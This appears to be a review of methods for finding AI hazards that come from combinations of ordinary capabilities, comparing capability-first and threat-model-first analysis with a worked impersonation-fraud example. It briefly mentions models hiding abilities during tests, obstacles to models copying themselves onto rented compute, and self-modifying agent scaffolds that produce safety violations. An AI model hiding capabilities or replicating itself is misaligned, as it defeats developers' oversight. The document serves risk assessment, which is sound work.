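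Critics also worry about what happens when a developer drops a risk from its tracked categories, as OpenAI did with persuasion in 2025. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, one such critique, argues that the first version of OpenAI's framework set the Critical level of persuasion so high that society could not have dealt with it, and that developers should track risks long before they become problems. A usage policy can forbid manipulation, but it does not measure how close the next model is to that level.

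### Getting the scarce ability elsewhere

A group that lacks a scarce ability may be able to hire someone who has it. The participants in Hong and colleagues' study had to work alone, but a real group could include a trained biologist, and the AI would then only have to help with everything else. Bengio and colleagues report that one of the obstacles to models copying themselves is that they could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computing, but a person could pass such a check for the model in a few minutes.

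Defenders can answer that expertise remains scarce even when a group can pay for it. There are few trained virologists, most would refuse, and approaching one may alert the police. But if an operation used to require six specialists and AI can replace five of them, many more groups can afford the sixth.

Software may also supply the scarce ability. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. General-purpose agents can increasingly operate such tools for people who lack the expertise.

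Some developers withhold details of their tools to prevent misuse. The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether coding agents can reconstruct a tool from limited public information. An agent that succeeds has used ordinary programming and research skills to produce a scarce ability. A developer who tested the same model only on biology questions could miss this ability, because it appears only after the agent has had time to build the tool.

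### When the argument holds

Watching a scarce ability protects against every combination that leads to a given harm if all of the following are true:

- Every route to the harm requires the ability, including routes that rely on scale, privileged access or slow accumulation.
- The developer sets the threshold no higher than the level the harm requires.
- Tests reveal the ability under realistic conditions, with the best available scaffold and enough time, even if the model tries to hide it.
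- Attackers cannot get the ability from an accomplice, a specialised tool or another developer's model, or somebody effectively controls those sources.

The case of a novice building a biological weapon whose only help is a well-tested model comes close to meeting these conditions. If a trained virologist joins the novice, the model no longer has to supply the scarce ability, and its ordinary skill at planning, purchasing and record-keeping begins to matter.

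## What does starting from capabilities find, and what does it miss?

A developer that can't rely on watching one scarce ability has to examine combinations. Capability-first identification does this in five steps:

1. List what the model can do and what a customer could connect it to.
2. Form combinations of the items on the list.
3. Ask what harm each combination could enable, and against whom.
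4. Discard the combinations for which nobody can describe a plausible harm.
5. Pass the rest to testers, who check whether a real system can cause the harm.

With complete knowledge, a search that starts from capabilities would find the same hazards as one that works back from harms. In practice, the result depends on which capabilities people list and how many combinations they have time to examine. Three published versions of this search differ sharply on both.

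### Every combination of cognitive skills

*A Systematic Approach to AI Risk Analysis Through Cognitive Capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the most ambitious and least developed version of this approach. It divides what any task requires into knowledge, physical capabilities and cognitive capabilities. It sets aside knowledge, because information has no effect until something can process it or act on it, and physical capabilities, because they are fairly easy to monitor. The analyst then uses a catalogue of risks and a taxonomy of 15 to 50 cognitive capabilities to work out which risks each possible combination of capabilities might enable.

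This is the only one of the three versions that would examine combinations of every size, but it is an untested suggestion. The post doesn't choose a taxonomy or work through a single combination. Its author says it took 30 to 60 minutes and invites criticism.

Its restriction to cognitive skills would also hide many combination hazards. An agent that can log in to a company's bank account would look identical to one that can't. A coding assistant would also look the same before and after a user installs the file reader and the network helper, because neither add-on is a cognitive skill. The post argues that nearly all risks require cognitive capabilities, which is probably true, but a requirement that nearly all risks share does little to distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones.

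### Risks attached to single capabilities

Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, present the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which comes largely from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. It helps organisations govern the agents they build or use. (Singapore also has a separate document with a similar purpose, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).)

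The framework divides an agentic system into 20 elements. Four are components, such as memory, and three concern design, such as access controls. The other 13 are capabilities, which Khoo and colleagues define as actions the system can take with the tools it has. For example, "business transactions" covers the skill and the access needed to make a payment.

The analyst identifies risks by combining each element with one of three ways to fail and one of nine kinds of hazard. This gives 540 possible entries, many of which make no sense. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. The organisation then scores the impact and likelihood of each remaining risk from one to five, and sets aside risks that score below its own thresholds.

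Two hypothetical agents illustrate this. A research assistant with three capabilities has 38 applicable risks, of which 10 pass the thresholds. A tool that builds web apps for non-programmers has seven capabilities and 48 applicable risks, of which 25 pass, partly because the example company is more cautious.

The framework stays manageable because it examines capabilities one at a time. Adding a fourteenth capability would create only 27 more possible entries. GovTech's *Capability Risks*, an online version of the list, contains 45 risks, each tied to a single capability. Khoo and colleagues mention "combinatorial risks" that arise when capabilities interact, but only as an example of what may remain after an organisation has applied its controls. The procedure has no step for finding them. An organisation could complete every form without asking what its agent might do by combining web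 search with payments.

*AGENTSAFE* (2025) describes a related procedure, with the example of a financial trading agent that can write and run code, contact outside services and start transactions. The analyst lists an agent's capabilities and maps them to the categories in a public collection of AI risks. That collection, described in *The AI risk repository* (2024), contains 1,725 risks that researchers extracted from existing documents, and sorts most of them into 24 subdomains. Using it makes assessments easier to compare, but all its categories come from risks that somebody has already described.

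### Pairs of aspects and pathways to harm

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents the most thorough of the three versions. Its "aspect-oriented hazard analysis" lists 43 features of an AI system that could lead to harm: 32 capabilities, five areas of high-risk knowledge and six affordances, including "Speed & Scale" and access to resources. A separate list covers where harm could occur, from one person's finances to whole ecosystems.

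The analyst first takes each aspect in turn and asks what would become possible if it rose to the highest level plausible for the system while the others stayed fixed. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis. It can reveal a dangerous combination even though it varies only one aspect at a time, because the others remain in place. If an agent has everything it needs for the fraud except fluent conversation, the analyst can find the danger by imagining that its conversation improves. But if the agent lacks both conversation and planning, improving either one alone changes little, and the analyst may see no danger.

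In an optional step, the analyst asks whether each pair of aspects could create a new route to harm, make an existing one worse or change its nature. Five of the framework's 11 assessment protocols include this step, among them the one Wisakanto and colleagues recommend for standard use.

They give an example of a dangerous triple, in which logical reasoning, cybersecurity knowledge and privileged system access allow sophisticated attack planning. But they recommend cataloguing known and newly imagined threats rather than going through all combinations of three or more. The impersonation fraud has six components, so an analyst who followed this advice would look for it mainly by starting from threats.

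Once analysts have a possible hazard, they trace the steps from the system to the harm and work back from the harm to the system. They use a list of mechanisms to consider how harm might spread or grow along the way. One is "accumulation", in which small harms add up to a major one. For the fraud, considering accumulation could lead an assessor to add up thousands of losses that would each look minor.

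### A billion combinations

The number of combinations soon exceeds what people can review. The table is based on a list of thirty capabilities, ten minutes to review each combination, and a reviewer who works 2,000 hours a year.

| Combinations | Number | Time for one reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 435 | under two weeks |
| Triples | 4,060 | about four months |
| Sets of six | 593,775 | about 50 years |
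| All subsets | 1,073,741,824 | about 89,000 years |

Each capability added to the list doubles the number of subsets to review. A list of 15, the low end of the LessWrong post's range, has 32,768 subsets, which one person could review in less than three years. A list of 50 has about 1.1 quadrillion. Comparing each subset with the repository's 24 subdomains would multiply the number of questions by 24.

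Most of this work would be redundant. If six of the thirty capabilities are enough for a fraud, so is every larger set that contains them, and there are nearly 16.8 million such sets. An analyst who has found the six doesn't need to look for the same fraud in the larger sets. Conversely, showing that a particular set of 25 capabilities was safe would show that all 33.5 million of its subsets were safe too, provided none of the 25 was protective. This second shortcut is less useful in practice, because few people could confidently say that 25 capabilities of a modern AI system are harmless together.

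### What each way of pruning loses

Checking only pairs of components is the simplest way to save time, but it misses hazards that need three. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that revise their own scaffolds as they work, by changing their stored memories, instructions and tools. In its example, one update adds Bob to a list of authorised users, and another adds a bank account that authorised users can open. Either update is safe alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

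The researchers tested pairs of updates that were each safe and useful alone. In a simulated bank, 22 of 157 pairs (14%) led to a safety violation. In a much broader benchmark, 19 of 1,243 pairs (1.5%) did, and in a third benchmark, two of 11 did. They then tested triples in which every update and every pair was safe. Testing only pairs would have missed the violations they found, which occurred in 15 of 138 triples in the bank and three of 578 in the broader benchmark.

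These updates were small changes to a scaffold around one model, Qwen3-32B, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often general skills combine dangerously. The results still show that hazards needing three parts occur in working software, even when no attacker has designed the parts to fit together.

Analysts can also merge similar capabilities to leave fewer pairs to review. Wisakanto and colleagues sort their aspects, including the places where harm could occur, into ten groups, which form only 45 pairs. But persuasive writing and sustained conversation would probably both fall under "Richness of Engagement", so analysts who reviewed only pairs of groups would miss how one adds to the other.

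Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks supported by research or real cases. This rule loses the most because it excludes combinations that nobody has yet tried or studied, which are the kind that a search for unknown hazards is meant to find. The rule suits an organisation that wants a short list of well-understood problems, but a developer looking for new ones should apply it only when deciding what to test first.

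Analysts can save time with less risk of missing a hazard by reviewing only the combinations that include a changed capability. If one of thirty capabilities improves, only 29 pairs and a tenth of all triples (406) include it. The remaining combinations are no more dangerous than before, provided that the earlier review was sound and that cost, tools and access have stayed the same. This saves less time when a new model improves at many things at once, as often happens.

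Test results can also mislead a developer who uses them to rule out a combination permanently. In one set of experiments in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, DeepSeek-V4 carried out a harmful action in more than 90% of trials when it had a risky pair of add-ons, while Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did so less often. A developer who tested the pair only on one of the more resistant models might have wrongly ruled it out for every model.

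### Letting an AI system do the first pass

The LessWrong post suggests using AI to make the analysis feasible. A model could quickly review hundreds of thousands of combinations and pass the worrying ones to people. But it might judge the items in a combination separately and conclude that the combination is harmless because each item is.

Some older models made a similar mistake with physical sensor readings. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested five models, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 60 scenarios. The models were nearly perfect at noticing when one sensor exceeded its limit, scoring from 0.975 to 1. When several readings were high but each stayed below its own limit, the models gave no precautionary warning, and their scores on two measures ranged from 0 to 0.208 and from 0 to 0.592.

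Iqbal describes all these scores as near zero, which understates the highest. Today's leading models may do much better, and assessing sensor readings differs from imagining misuse. But the failure closely resembles the one a search for combination hazards has to avoid, so developers should check for it before relying on a model's review. They could hide some combinations known to be dangerous among those the model reviews and count how many it flags.

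False alarms are also a problem. If a model wrongly flagged 1% of the 593,775 sets of six, people would have to review nearly 6,000 harmless ones. At ten minutes each, that would take one person about six months of full-time work.

A narrower search is easier. Whenever part of an agent's scaffold changed, Zhang and colleagues' software listed possible interactions between the new part and related ones, and a language model only filtered that list. The software then checked the remaining interactions when the running agent was about to use them. The system checked 20% to 34% of the agent's proposed actions and reduced the rate of dangerous interactions to at most 1.27% in each benchmark. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that selective methods miss some failures. This approach also works only on an agent that is already running, so developers can't use it before release to find out what customers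 might build.

### The fraud, starting from its parts

Suppose an analyst has listed the six components of the impersonation fraud but has no fraud in mind. Six items form 57 combinations of two or more, which one person could review in a day or two. The pairs suggest only parts of a fraud. Research and persuasive writing produce a convincing letter with no way to send it, while writing and access to accounts produce spam. An agent that can choose its victims, talk to them for days and collect their money appears only in the larger combinations.

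Lists of known threats already include this fraud, so finding it is not much of a success. The repository has a subdomain for fraud and manipulation. The workbook for Wisakanto and colleagues' method gives a new scam that steals about $20 million as an example of harm at the lowest of its six severity levels.

The search becomes more useful if the analyst asks what else the six components could do. An agent that can research people, write persuasively, answer questions and track thousands of cases could also file appeals against official decisions. It might find every parking fine, planning decision and rejected benefit claim in a country, write a well-argued appeal for each, and answer officials' requests for more information. Nobody has to lie or break the law. But if a few companies offered this service cheaply, appeals offices might receive more cases than they could handle, and people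 with urgent claims could wait years. None of the repository's 24 subdomains obviously fits this harm, and an analyst who started from criminals and their aims would have little reason to think of it.

An analyst using the Singapore framework would find some of the risks that make up the fraud. GovTech's list includes misleading people about who wrote a message, under official communications, and unauthorised payments, under business transactions. However, the procedure doesn't prompt the analyst to combine the two. The framework also considers three kinds of failure, in which an agent malfunctions, an outsider manipulates an agent, or a tool breaks. None of these covers the gang's agent, which does exactly what its owner wants. That limit is reasonable for an organisation checking its own agents, but a model developer who used the framework would overlook customers who deliberately misuse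 the model.

Any list of what an AI system can do will also leave out what a crime requires from other sources. The gang has to move the stolen money on before a bank freezes it, which may take accomplices with accounts in several countries. An analyst who considers only the agent's skills and connections may overlook this, and so underestimate how hard the fraud is and miss one of the best places to stop it.

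### Does this order reduce confirmation bias?

The LessWrong post calls the capabilities-first approach "generally superior" because it reduces confirmation bias. An analyst who starts from a particular risk may look for reasons to blame the capabilities they already suspected. The post argues that starting from a set of capabilities lets the analyst think like a red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to test it) and ask what the set makes possible.

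Working through a list does force people to consider dull combinations they would otherwise skip, and the appeals example came from doing so. But the reviewer still has to imagine the harm, and familiar harms come to mind most easily. A cybersecurity specialist, for example, will probably see an intrusion in any set that includes coding. The method in the post makes this worse by starting with a catalogue of risks as well as a list of capabilities, so an analyst who follows it literally can only match combinations to harms already in the catalogue.

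The analyst's beliefs also affect the list of capabilities. Treating persuasion as one capability rather than three, or leaving it out, changes which hazards the search can find. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that assessors may anchor on the categories and examples they are given, and so overlook unconventional risks.

Asking what a combination could enable may also introduce the opposite bias. People can invent a frightening story about almost any set of skills, and a reviewer whose job is to find hazards has a reason to do so. If nearly every combination passes the plausibility check, the review does little to help testers decide where to start.

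There is very little evidence on how well any of these methods performs. Khoo and colleagues leave empirical validation of their risks and controls to future work. Experts consulted by Wisakanto and colleagues thought working in both directions was a promising way to overcome cognitive biases, but that is an opinion about the combined method, not a measurement of how well starting from capabilities works. Their workbook was still in early user testing when they described it, and they had yet to produce full case studies.

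A fair trial of the two approaches would take relatively few resources. Two groups of analysts could spend the same number of hours listing hazards for the same AI system, one starting from its capabilities and the other from possible harms. Judges who didn't know which group wrote which list could then count the plausible hazards on each, check how many known hazards each group missed, and later compare the lists with real incidents. No one appears to have published such a trial for AI systems.

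## What does starting from threat models find, and what does it miss?

A developer who starts from harms has far fewer combinations to examine, because the only ones that matter are those that lead to an outcome already on the list. Threat-model-first identification takes six steps:

1. Name an outcome to prevent.
2. Name the actor who would cause it, with their skills, money and time.
3. Break the route to the outcome into stages.
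4. List the alternative ways to complete each stage.
5. Mark the ones that a model could carry out or make easier.
6. Estimate how much the model's help changes the likelihood, cost or scale of the outcome.

The fourth step keeps the work manageable. If a route has six stages and an attacker can complete each in three ways, the analyst writes down 18 entries to cover all 729 possible routes.

Alternative methods help an attacker more when there is time to try several. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, therefore treat stages where an attacker can try several methods differently from stages that allow only one. If two independent methods each work 60% of the time, an attacker who can try both succeeds 84% of the time, compared with 60% for one who must choose a single method. Fraudsters, for example, can try several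 ways of opening a bank account but may get only one chance to approach a victim.

Companies and research institutes widely use threat modelling to identify risks, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) reports that members model threats by holding expert workshops and tabletop exercises, commissioning forecasts and studying the history of comparable technologies. Analysts may also begin with a model's capabilities, and the Forum thinks effective threat modelling typically combines both approaches.

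### Meta's list of outcomes

Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated April 2026, follows this procedure closely. Meta first names catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Its experts then write threat scenarios that describe how each outcome might come about, and list the "enabling capabilities" that each scenario requires.

One of the cybersecurity outcomes is significant financial loss through large-scale fraud, extortion and scams. Its scenario mentions impersonation and lists tasks that AI might automate: choosing victims, writing messages, inventing personalities, winning a victim's trust, evading detection, coordinating across platforms and moving the money. Most of these are everyday tasks in the impersonation fraud.

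METR's December 2025 comparison did not explicitly list automated fraud among developers' threat models. But Meta's framework names the whole operation, so the fraud fails the coverage test there and doesn't count as a combination hazard. It still counts as one under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

The two companies used similar rules but reached different results. Meta requires an outcome to be plausible, catastrophic, impossible at that scale or cost without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or irremediable. It leaves gradual harms to other processes, yet it includes fraud, whose losses build up over months. The severity rule may explain the difference, because Meta gives no figure for "significant financial loss", whereas OpenAI requires hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Meta also sees a great deal of fraud on its own services. In a threat report, Meta (2026) describes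 acting against a network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used AI-generated posts to find targets for gift-card fraud.

### Thresholds based on a model's contribution

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares several kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is based on the computing power used to train a model, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A risk threshold limits the probability and size of the harm, which is what people care about but is hard to estimate for AI. Capability thresholds fall between these two. An outcome-based threshold, the kind Meta uses, depends on how much a model would help someone bring about a listed outcome. The Forum suggests that outcome-based thresholds could link capability thresholds to risk thresholds.

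Meta rates a model "High" if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to any threat scenario, meaning the model would be a material factor in the outcome. It rates a model "Critical" if continued development alone could contribute that much, or if deployment could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Every other model is rated "Moderate or lower".

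In the first version, from February 2025, the main standard was whether a model would uniquely enable a scenario, that is, be an essential controlling factor in it. A model that supplies ordinary skills would seldom meet that standard, because a gang can hire writers or buy scripts. The new standard, whether the model is a material factor, suits combination hazards better because such a model can easily meet it. However, Meta doesn't quantify "material", so two careful assessors could disagree about it. Meta also softened the consequence of a High rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

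Meta's tests for fraud are less developed than its tests for hacking. A model that solves at least 75% of the simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten tries at each, gets a provisional High rating until it has taken harder, more realistic tests. Meta gives no comparable score for fraud. Its experts look for the largest bottlenecks in current scam operations and test whether the model could remove them. The framework gives two examples of such bottlenecks, which are moving money through chains of accounts without triggering anti-money-laundering controls and running tens of thousands of realistic accounts on several platforms.

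Both are much harder than writing a convincing message. If a gang already has someone to launder its money, a model that handles everything else could greatly expand the operation and still score poorly on the laundering test. Meta may also test the ordinary skills, but it is withholding the full list of steps and capabilities while it works out how to balance transparency with security.

### The fraud, starting from the loss

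Suppose the outcome is that impersonators steal the savings of large numbers of people, and the actor is a gang of three people who can't program. An analyst might write out the route as follows, with illustrative hours.

| Stage | Alternatives | Hours per case by hand | Could a model do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a victim and someone the victim trusts | Search public profiles, buy stolen data, or post bait and wait for replies | 2 | Yes |
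| Write the first message | Write it individually or adapt a script | 0.5 | Yes |
| Win trust and ask for money | Email, chat or telephone | 6 | Yes |
| Track the case and decide what to do next | Spreadsheet or custom software | 0.5 | Yes |
| Collect the money and move it on | Accomplices' accounts, cryptocurrency or gift cards | 1 | Only in part |

Research, writing, conversation, coding and planning all appear because the route requires them, and nobody had to suspect them beforehand. The last row also includes the movement of the money, which a list of the agent's abilities would leave out.

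The table also helps with the sixth step. A gang of three people working a combined 6,000 hours a year can handle 600 cases by hand, at ten hours each. If a model takes over only the conversation, each case needs four hours and the gang can handle 2.5 times as many. Automating only the research adds 25%, and automating only the first message or only the record-keeping adds about 5%. Someone who tested the four skills separately and multiplied the gains would predict that the gang could handle about three and a half times as many cases.

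The actual increase is tenfold, because automating all four leaves one hour of human work per case. Writing the first message looks almost irrelevant when people do everything else, but once a model does the other three jobs, automating it too raises the number of cases by half. The gain from an ordinary skill therefore depends on which other stages the gang has already automated, so the analyst has to estimate the effect on the whole route. (The calculation assumes that working time is what limits the gang.)

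### A threat model with numbers

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, wants developers to assign probabilities to such routes. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose that a developer first decide how much risk is tolerable, for example at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer would then use threat models to work out which test results, combined with which safeguards, keep the risk below that limit.

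Few such threat models are public. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* notes the shortage and offers one for self-spreading software like WannaCry and NotPetya, which destroyed data around the world in 2017. Murray and colleagues built nine, for attacks ranging from an amateur's invoice fraud to espionage by a leading state.

Murray and colleagues' most thoroughly studied model concerns ransomware. In it, criminal groups of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal data, encrypt the computers and demand payment. The researchers took the stages of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, keeping 11 of its 14 tactics. They counted an attack as successful only if all 11 succeeded. They calculated the expected damage per year by multiplying the number of groups, the attacks per group, the chance of success and the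 damage per successful attack.

| | Without AI | With AI of late 2025, most likely value | With AI, 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 4 to 58 |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 215 | 71 to 588 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 6.4% | 1.6% | 0.4% to 15% |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.65 million | $0.70 million | $0.28 million to $1.84 million |
| Chance that the victim pays | 30% | 34% | 12% to 63% |
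| Ransom, if paid | $0.55 million | $0.63 million | $0.19 million to $1.14 million |
| Total damage per year | $102 million | $103 million | $9 million to $1.75 billion |

The first two columns can't be compared directly, although they appear to show that AI makes success less likely and hardly changes the damage. The figures without AI are best guesses, multiplied together to give the total. The figures with AI are the peaks of lopsided distributions, whose averages can be much higher. When Murray and colleagues compared the averages, they found that AI raised the chance of success in seven of the nine scenarios, including this one.

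The upper estimate of total damage is about 200 times the lower one, and even this range may be too narrow. The range comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the roles of five different experts. Nine human experts who considered the same scenario expected AI to increase the damage much more, in some cases over ten times as much. The inputs that assume no AI are also uncertain. The figure of 200 attacks a year is a compromise between three calculations that gave 150, 350 and 400. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

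The comparisons between scenarios are more informative about combinations, although they also rest mostly on simulated experts. None of the four main factors accounted for most of the increase across the nine scenarios. Increasing each factor by 50% looks modest alone, but increasing all four by that much would multiply the damage by about five. The AI of late 2025 produced the largest relative increase in the simplest scenario, in which an amateur with at most $1,000 sends phishing emails, gets into a company's mailbox and alters a real invoice. The simulated experts attributed this increase to AI's help with researching targets and writing personalized emails.

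Murray and colleagues had no suitable test of those skills. They inferred how much the model would help from its scores on two hacking benchmarks, and for ransom negotiations they had to use one they considered a poor match. Starting from the harm had led them to an ordinary skill, persuasion, that their tests didn't measure.

A commenter called Fabien on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's shorter account of the work, doubted that all this detail improves the estimate and suggested asking experts directly how much damage a model would cause. The multiplication treats its factors as independent, but more profitable attacks attract more attackers, and heavy losses lead victims to improve their defences. SaferAI's researchers agreed that these are limitations, but replied that narrow questions are easier for experts to answer, and that experts who give only a total may each be imagining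 a different attack.

Fabien may be right about the total. But the detailed version is more useful for finding combination hazards, even if its total is less accurate, because readers can't tell from a single damage figure which skills contributed to it. The detail is expensive to get. Consulting human experts on the ransomware scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

### Environment, source and capability

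Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) combines the two starting points. It describes each threat by the model's deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that enables it. It sets "red lines" at unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" at scenarios that could lead to them. Considering the deployment environment makes affordances an explicit part of the analysis.

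The lab then tested 18 models in seven areas, most of which are capabilities or kinds of behaviour, such as persuasion, hacking and self-replication. In July 2025 it found that none had crossed a red line, but most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion.

One experiment closely resembled the impersonation fraud. Several agents worked together to obtain money or sensitive information through impersonation and other deception. It was the only experiment to which the lab assigned no risk zone, because it considered the relationship between a model's capability and risk insufficient for assessing collusion. A three-part description can therefore identify a combination without providing a way to rate it. (Concordia AI, which developed the underlying framework with the lab, has since written another with the Chinese developer Z.AI. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight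 AI Risk Management Framework*, cover models whose weights anyone can download.)

### Outcomes that nobody listed

An analyst can't work back from a harm that nobody has thought of. Murray and colleagues chose their nine scenarios partly by favouring attacks that were already common and removing ones that seemed unrealistic. They acknowledge that entirely new threats would need a different method. Even a foreseeable attack is hard to model if nobody carries it out today, because the number of attackers without AI is zero, and multiplying it to account for AI assistance still gives zero.

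Starting with an attacker can also lead developers to miss harms that have none, such as appeals offices being overwhelmed by honest claims. The North Korean remote-worker scheme is easy to miss because employers receive real work for the salaries they pay, so it may not appear on a list of ways to lose money.

For loss of control, Meta partly avoids the problem by treating the failure of a safeguard as the outcome, instead of trying to list every catastrophe. For example, a developer might no longer be able to evaluate a model before release or monitor it in use. Many catastrophes, including some that nobody has described, could happen only after one of these failures. A similar outcome for fraud might be that banks can no longer tell real customers from automated ones. This approach works only where many harms have to get past the same safeguard, and no such safeguard protects the appeals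 offices.

### Routes that people would take

Threat modellers tend to assume that an AI system would do a job the way people do. MITRE ATT&CK, for example, organises attacks into steps familiar from human attackers. Guru and colleagues found that the catalogue they used had no entry for the orchestration that seemed to distinguish the Chinese espionage group.

The fraud table has the same weakness. It allows two hours to find each victim because human gangs can't talk to everyone. An agent that can hold a conversation for pennies could message a million strangers and continue with whoever replied. The gift-card network on Meta's services already used automated posts to find targets. An analyst who thought the fraud required careful research might wrongly conclude that a model with poor research skills was safe.

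Bottlenecks also change as AI improves. SaferAI's human experts estimated that, without AI, ransomware groups fail more often at gaining administrator access to a computer than at spreading to other computers. For groups using the AI of late 2025, they estimated the opposite. A developer whose tests still focused on gaining administrator access would then be measuring the smaller obstacle. Meta's approach to fraud carries this risk because it depends on identifying the largest current bottlenecks.

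The estimate of how much a model helps can become outdated in a similar way. Developers often compare a new model with what is already available. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this can lead to "risk creep", in which each model adds too little to matter by itself but the total keeps growing. If five releases each automate a little more of the fraud, a developer might approve all five.

### Ways to keep a threat model open

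Open-ended red teaming can find risks that a threat model has missed, because testers try to make a system cause harm without being limited to a list of known risks. Campos and colleagues recommend that developers use both their own staff and outside testers, and commit not to suppress what outsiders find. In their example, a threat model might assume that a model can help with biological weapons only if it learned the relevant facts in training, but if the model can read very long documents, a user could supply those facts in the prompt. If testers discovered this, analysts would revise that route to harm in the threat model.

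To find combination hazards, testers need the tools and accounts that customers will have, since a model without them can't carry out the fraud. They also need access before a model passes a capability threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a policy that requires red teaming only after that point and doesn't direct the red teaming at unknown risks. Under that policy, testers would never see a model that stays below the threshold but is dangerous because it combines several ordinary skills.

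Regularly revising threat models helps when bottlenecks move. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) calls for regular updates as new attack methods appear and the balance between attackers and defenders changes. Meta reviews its framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate. But less than a year after Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign, every class of attacker the company investigated was using the same method. A developer that relied on an annual review alone could have missed the whole change, so incidents and new tools should also trigger a revision.

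Outside experts can add outcomes and routes that a developer's staff wouldn't think of, and Meta invites them to workshops for this purpose. A hacking specialist will probably improve the existing hacking scenarios, while a bank's fraud investigator or an official who handles appeals is more likely to suggest a new scenario. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers consult people from fields that their frameworks don't yet cover.

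Such people are hard to recruit. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for their study, and nine took part. The researchers also warn that experts who review a finished model may stay too close to its figures. They suggest having several experts build their own models before seeing anyone else's. This takes more effort but gives each expert a chance to propose a different route.

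## What have other industries learned about starting from parts or from losses?

Engineers have compared the two starting points by applying different methods to the same brakes, aircraft equipment or power-plant systems. The results give some support to starting from losses, but in the most detailed comparison, each method missed more than a quarter of the known hazards.

### How the two methods work

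Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from parts. An engineer divides a system into components, notes what each one is for, lists the ways it could fail, and traces each failure up to its effect on the whole system. To rank the failures, the engineer can score each one from 1 to 5 on how severe the effect is, how probable the effect is, and how hard the cause is to detect. Multiplying the scores gives a priority between 1 and 125.

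Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT has developed since 2004, starts from losses. It has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the system as a set of controllers, which may be people, teams or software, with the commands they give and the feedback they receive.
3. For each command, ask whether it could be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to continue it for too long or too short a time. A command that is dangerous in one of these ways is an "unsafe control action".
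4. Work out how each unsafe control action could come about.

For the coding assistant with one add-on that reads files and another that accesses the network, an engineer using FMEA would ask what happens if the file reader opens the wrong file or the network add-on loses its connection. The engineer could easily miss the theft of a private file, because both add-ons work correctly throughout. An engineer using STPA would start with the loss of private data, list "send data" among the assistant's commands, and ask when that command would be dangerous, such as when the data came from a private file.

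FMEA also differs from capability-first identification, although both start from parts. An analyst using FMEA looks for ways the parts can fail, while one who starts from an AI system's capabilities looks for what they make possible when they work. In the impersonation fraud, a failure usually protects the victim, because an agent that loses track of a conversation arouses suspicion. Evidence against FMEA is therefore only indirect evidence against starting from capabilities.

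### Accidents without a broken part

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argues that two or more failures, which may be small, can interact in ways designers did not anticipate and so defeat the safeguards. Two properties make a system vulnerable. One is interactive complexity, which *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a critique of the theory, describes as the potential for unfamiliar, unplanned and unexpected interactions. The other is tight coupling, which lets one failure quickly cause the next. Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because they are inevitable in a system with both properties, even if they are rare.

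The accidents Perrow describes still begin with something going wrong, if only slightly. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that accidents increasingly involve components that all work as designed. Software, for example, seldom breaks, but it can do exactly what its developers wanted in a situation where that is dangerous. Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control, in which people and machines have to keep the whole system within safe limits.

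One of Leveson's examples is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. It did react, and produced gas. An automatic system then closed the outlet to the flare, as designed, to keep liquid out, but this also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded.

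The protective equipment had worked as designed. Scientists had once shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but nobody repeated the tests after the catalyst's composition changed.

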